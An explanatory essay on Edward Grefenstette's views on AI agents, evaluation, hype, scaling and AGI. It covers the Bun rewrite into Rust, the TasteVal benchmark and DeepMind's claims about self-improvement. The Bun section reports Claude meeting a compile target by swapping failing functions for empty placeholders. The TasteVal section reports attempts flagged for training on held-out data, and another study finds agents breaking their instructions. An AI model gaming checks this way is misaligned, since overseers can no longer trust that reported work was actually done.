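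Other researchers had already tried something similar with tasks that a program can check. In the Self-Challenging framework, which Amplify Partners also describes, a model explores a set of tools and writes a task for itself, along with code that tests for success, a solution that passes and some attempts that should fail. The model trains on the tasks that survive this filter. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, more than doubled its performance on two tool-use benchmarks without any human-written training tasks. Because the filter needs a test that a program can run, it would help with finding a fare under £100 but not with finding a pleasant trip.

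### Open-ended agents that help people

In March 2025, Grefenstette advertised a position on DeepMind's autonomous assistants team in London, which was working on open-ended agents that "help humans be better at doing things we love". In July he was looking for one or two more researchers to build agents that help people do human things better "rather than replace them".

These are job advertisements, so they state an aim without evidence that the team had achieved it. The aim makes evaluation harder. A measure that counts finished tasks gives the same score to an assistant that plans a holiday with someone and one that takes over the planning, even if planning was the part the person enjoyed.

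"Open-ended" also has a technical meaning. Tim Rocktäschel, Grefenstette's co-author on the 2022 paper, used it in the abstract of an ICLR talk, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, to describe systems that keep producing things that are new but still learnable. Unsupervised environment design is a modest example, since the designer keeps generating mazes that are new to the agent but not too hard for it.

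Grefenstette's *Open Problems and Interesting Directions for Open-Ended Agents* (2025) was the first of six invited talks at a NeurIPS workshop on training environments for agents, held on 7 December. Judging by the titles in NeurIPS's *Scaling Environment for Agents (SEA)* (2025), at least three of the other talks were about evaluation, so the field was still giving much of its attention to the subject he had complained about a year earlier.

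The conference's listing has no abstract, and Amplify Partners' account is only a paragraph long. According to that account, he wanted agents to write reward conditions that people can read, but also to be able to set objectives that people do not understand. He suggested looking at how people come to have goals, starting with dual inheritance theory, the idea that people inherit culture as well as genes and that the two shape each other. He then asked what could play a similar role in building and training agents.

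If the paragraph is accurate, the second of those wishes is hard to reconcile with his thread. People cannot check that a score still matches human judgement if they don't understand what it rewards. He may have had an answer, or may have meant something narrower, such as intermediate goals that serve a purpose people do understand, but an investor's one-paragraph summary is not enough to tell.

### A rewrite with a million checks

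Much of the progress since the thread has been on tasks that can be scored easily and reliably. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training on automatically verifiable rewards, such as those for mathematics and code puzzles, as the major new training stage of 2025.

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how far agents can get under these conditions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described using Claude to translate the program's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. It took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, seeing only the changes and none of the reasoning behind them.

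Most of Grefenstette's questions had good answers for this job. The use was clear, because the new program had to do what the old one did. Bun's developers also had a test suite that makes more than a million checks, and because they had written it in a third language, TypeScript, it could test the Rust version unchanged. The full run cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

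Even so, the agents sometimes met a target without doing the work. Sumner wrote that when Claude was told to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop it. Before merging the new code, he checked by hand that the tests were running. The Bun team later found and fixed 19 bugs that the tests had missed. In one, Rust kept a line of code in the debugging version but left it out of the finished program.

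Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is not neutral. But the result is public, and Willison found the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer.

### Research with and without a score

Unlike translating a program, research consists largely of choosing what to do next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent ran it and reported back, and the model decided what to try next. This cycle could repeat for up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

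A model's multiplier was the amount of computing an expert needed to reach a score, divided by the amount the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, had doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

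Grefenstette's claim that measures for complex agents were lacking is therefore no longer true of this kind of work, although each problem took about 30 hours to design, not counting the experts' time. Another model audited every attempt for cheating, and people confirmed what it flagged. The most common violation was training on data that the rules had set aside for checking progress. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the current frontier models.

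The problems are open-ended in that nobody prescribes the method, but a program can score the result. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they warn that this may make research judgement seem more automated than it is.

Many kinds of research have no such score. Developers can train a model against an automated test millions of times, but not against an expert's opinion that takes an afternoon to form. Slow human judgement may also hold back the use of agents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, to limit how fast AI transforms society.

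*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) relied on expert judgement in two case studies. Agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions, so they could not look up the answers, and the researchers who had written those submissions reviewed the agents' papers. The study then examined complete records of the agents' work to find out why they had failed, and identified several recurring problems, including agents that broke their instructions.

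## Hype, AGI and the limits of scaling

On 14 April 2024 Grefenstette asked on X whether "vacuous hype" had got worse or only sounded different, now that people wrote it in Gen Z phrases such as "we're so back". He didn't name a company or a particular claim. Elsewhere he has more specifically criticised three things: exaggerated claims about what AI systems can do, self-promotion by people in the industry, and the belief that enough money and computing power will solve the remaining problems. These don't always go together. For example, a founder who posts every day about the joy of building may claim nothing false about the product.

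### Claims about what systems can do

Grefenstette gave his fullest answer about hype in the Reddit session of December 2022, when someone asked whether AI was over-hyped as blockchain had been. He replied that there was definitely a "hype train", that it had produced popular contrarians, and that both camps had valid arguments and garbage ones. One argument he thought healthy was that people are too quick to conclude from an impressive demo that a system is robust and general.

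Some invented numbers show how easily this happens. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, and a mistake at any step ruins the job, it will finish correctly about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the developer films ten attempts, there is almost a 99% chance that at least one works. The developer can show only that attempt without lying, and viewers will then expect a system that nearly always works.

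He was equally wary of people who announce that progress has stopped. In his account, neural networks for language revived around 2012 to 2014, cooled for a few years, and took off again with GPT-3 and LaMDA. He wrote that whenever one area seemed to plateau, another sped up.

In spring 2023, Grefenstette played down a good result for his employer, Cohere, whose model had just ranked first out of 36 on a Stanford leaderboard. He told Analytics India Magazine that the ranking was a "nice marketing moment" but that people should take leaderboards with a grain of salt. He added that Stanford had not yet tested GPT-4, and that he expected this to change the result.

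### Self-promotion

In autumn 2025 he wrote several posts, which SuperX has copied, about how people in San Francisco's technology scene present themselves online. On 13 October he wished they would post more about their products and less about being founders and how great the city is. He said they reminded him of the posers in 1990s skateboarding. Two weeks later he complained that the "instagrammafication of entrepreneurship" had spread to research, where some people cared more about being in the room than about building anything. On 3 November he joked that a secret law must require such posts, and the next day he explained that he disliked the "monoculture" but had nothing against the city or start-ups that need to hustle.

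These comments are not about whether the technology works, and some reflect local pride. On 27 October, Grefenstette mocked the idea that London was behind, pointing out that about 2,000 Google DeepMind staff worked there. The same day, he was pleased that Cohere, a company from outside Silicon Valley, seemed to be on its way to going public.

He had been more constructive on 26 August, when he described the top people he knew who were likely to "write the future of AI". He said they were mostly at L5 and L6, roughly the senior and staff grades at a large technology company. They had fairly small egos and few followers. They did not work in a big company's generative AI or superintelligence division and were not making more than $100 million in "panic-driven reorgs".

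Grefenstette named nobody, so outsiders can't check the prediction. A research director may well notice talent before the public does. But most researchers are in the middle ranks, so most of the good ones are probably there too, and more senior people usually decide whose ideas get enough computing power for a proper test. Grefenstette, a director with more than 42,000 followers, does not fit his own description and did not claim to.

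### What more computing power buys

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, or compute. As these grow, a model's test loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen) falls in a regular way. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* explains why the usual charts of this are deceptive. The line appears to march steadily downwards, but both axes are logarithmic, so each step along the bottom multiplies the compute instead of adding to it. A straight line on such a chart is a power law:

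loss = k × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute, k is a constant and α is a small number. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put α at about 0.05 for language models, which gives these results:

| Compute | Loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 |
| 10× | 0.89 |
| 100× | 0.79 |
| 1,000× | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.50 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining loss, so halving the loss takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much compute.

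Scaling is expensive for the reduction in loss it brings, but it may still be worthwhile. A small drop may separate a model that usually fails at a task from one that usually manages it, and the task may be worth a lot of money. Chips also get cheaper, and better methods reach the same loss with less compute.

Grefenstette wrote in December 2022 that he thought both model size and data size were giving diminishing returns. He saw plenty left to gain from better data, and he expected a new architecture to eventually replace the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. He admitted that few if any proposed variants had clearly beaten the original, especially when the same effort went into tuning the original. The training on verifiable rewards that Karpathy singled out in 2025 only partly fits this view. It is neither a larger pretraining run nor a new architecture, and it also uses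 a lot of compute.

A few months later, The Gradient Podcast spent about two minutes on the question "Where does scaling end?", but the published outline does not include his answer. According to *Lessons from Ed Grefenstette*, he told a Cohere question session that doubts about scaling are more useful as testable hypotheses about failure, as benchmarks or as tests with real users. The claim "A model trained with ten times the compute will still get half of these 200 trips wrong" is easier to test, and to prove wrong, than "Scaling is over".

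### Meta and the research bench

On 23 October 2025, as Meta was cutting jobs in its AI division, Grefenstette wrote on X that the division's leadership did not know how to build a "diverse and deep research bench" in case spending on scaling did not pay off. He added that it had not paid off at Meta.

The argument is about insurance, so it doesn't require scaling to fail. Suppose a company that puts its whole budget into scaling earns 200 if scaling works and nothing if it doesn't. If it diverts a tenth of the budget to other research, it earns 190 if scaling works and 80 if it doesn't. With p as the probability that scaling works, the mixed plan is better when

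190p + 80(1 − p) > 200p

which is true whenever p is below about 0.89. On these made-up figures, even a company that is 85% sure of scaling should pay for the bench.

The argument depends mostly on the figure of 80, which assumes that the company can turn its other research into something valuable. Grefenstette's own time at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) gives some reason to doubt this. He said in 2022 that FAIR had been almost completely separate from the business, like an academic lab that Facebook funded, and that he had little idea whether the company used anything he built. The claim about Meta's results is also weaker evidence about scaling than it looks, since a disappointing model may be due to poor execution.

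On 12 November 2025 he defended FAIR when people gloated over the departure of Yann LeCun, its founding director and a prominent critic of LLMs. He called the lab a "force for good" in the field, said people were free to disagree with LeCun's research, and argued that many of FAIR's later problems had been beyond LeCun's control. He had worked there for three years, so he was hardly neutral, but he had already praised FAIR in 2022 for publishing everything it did, calling it by far the most open lab of its kind, ahead of DeepMind and OpenAI. He also said at the time that he had left because he had lost confidence in Facebook's core business and assumed it would stop paying for independent research.

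### The evidence from his own employer

Some of the best evidence for scaling comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). So extra compute still seems to produce better models at a company that knows how to use it. This is consistent with what Grefenstette wrote about Meta, because he objected to relying on scaling alone, and "organisational investment" could include the kind of research staff he had in mind. Google did not say how much each factor contributed.

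DeepMind soon stressed a different cause, recursive self-improvement. In an interview on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. He meant that AI systems help researchers design, tune and debug the next ones, while people still oversee the process.

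Bao Yilong (2026), writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported a speech in which DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement the core investment case for the whole industry's spending. Sekhon conceded that AI revenue did not yet support that spending and that the technology was still far from a model that could redesign itself. He compared the present stage to using steam engines to build the next steam engines.

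If the bet succeeds, it will undermine Grefenstette's contrast between spending money and building a team of researchers, because companies will be able to buy some of their research by paying for computing power. If it fails, companies with a wide range of human researchers will benefit from having them.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Grefenstette works for a competitor of Meta, and when he wrote about diminishing returns he worked for Cohere, which could not outspend OpenAI. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst has been blunter. According to BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous*, he accused OpenAI's Sam Altman of hyping AGI, doubted that pure scaling could produce it, and preferred to talk about AI tools for the workplace, which Cohere sells. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the points that outsiders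 can check.

### AGI, "whatever that means for you"

Grefenstette wrote on Bluesky on 18 November 2024 that "deep down, everything is a minmax game". He added that better min-max objectives, as in the contest between the maze designer and the agent, would get us to AGI, "whatever that means for you".

If he meant the remark seriously, it commits him to the view that progress depends on what a system trains against, and that training a larger model on a fixed collection of text would not be enough by itself. That fits his doubts about scaling, though scaling is compatible with training against the game, since a larger model may also play it better. He did not define AGI or give a date.

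A year earlier, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind had proposed a definition in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, leaving out physical tasks but including the ability to learn new skills. A general system has to reach the standard on most of the range:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
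| Competent | At least the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The paper placed ChatGPT at the first level. One of its principles is to judge capabilities and ignore the process behind them, so a system trained through min-max games and one that was only scaled up would get the same rating for the same abilities. Grefenstette's remark, by contrast, describes a process but gives no standard for deciding when it has succeeded.

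The choice of definition matters in practice. On the DeepMind scale, a system that beats 99% of mathematicians but cannot learn an ordinary office job would be a virtuoso at mathematics, though it might not get past the first level as a general system. Bao describes AGI as matching or exceeding people at most economically valuable tasks, so the office job would count for more than the mathematics. Frosst defines AGI as "treating a computer like a person", which seems to depend partly on how people behave.

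In 2023, when Analytics India Magazine asked about the race to human-level AI, Grefenstette called himself a sceptic. He said evolution had fitted people to their own environment, so they are not completely general and not "the ceiling of what is possible". He objects here to treating human ability as the end goal, and his argument gives no reason to think that machines cannot reach it.

### Timelines and extinction risk

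He has made no known prediction of when AGI will arrive. He came closest in the Reddit session, where he said that people's main remaining strength was adapting quickly to new tasks, and that he did not expect machines to match it very soon, "perhaps naively". He said evolution had needed an enormous amount of varied experience to produce that ability, and he doubted that researchers could produce it with a mathematical shortcut. He also thought it was still unclear whether AI would match the way some people come up with new mathematical problems and solve them. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 bear only on solving problems, since people had posed the one that the models solved.

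In the same session, he said he did not want to dismiss fears of human extinction but had little interest in the "killer AI" storyline, since humans were already experts at destroying each other. That is a weak reason, because an existing danger does not make a new one smaller. He was more worried that AI would change the economy faster than people and professions could adapt, and could "only hope" that developers would build tools that assist workers before tools that replace them. When a reader objected that hope was not good enough, he agreed that the point deserved reflection and a response. He also wanted AI safety work to focus more on deepfakes and misinformation and less on extinction, though he noted that people still produced more misinformation than machines did.

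Two open letters made this dispute far more public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Grefenstette has made no known public comment on either.
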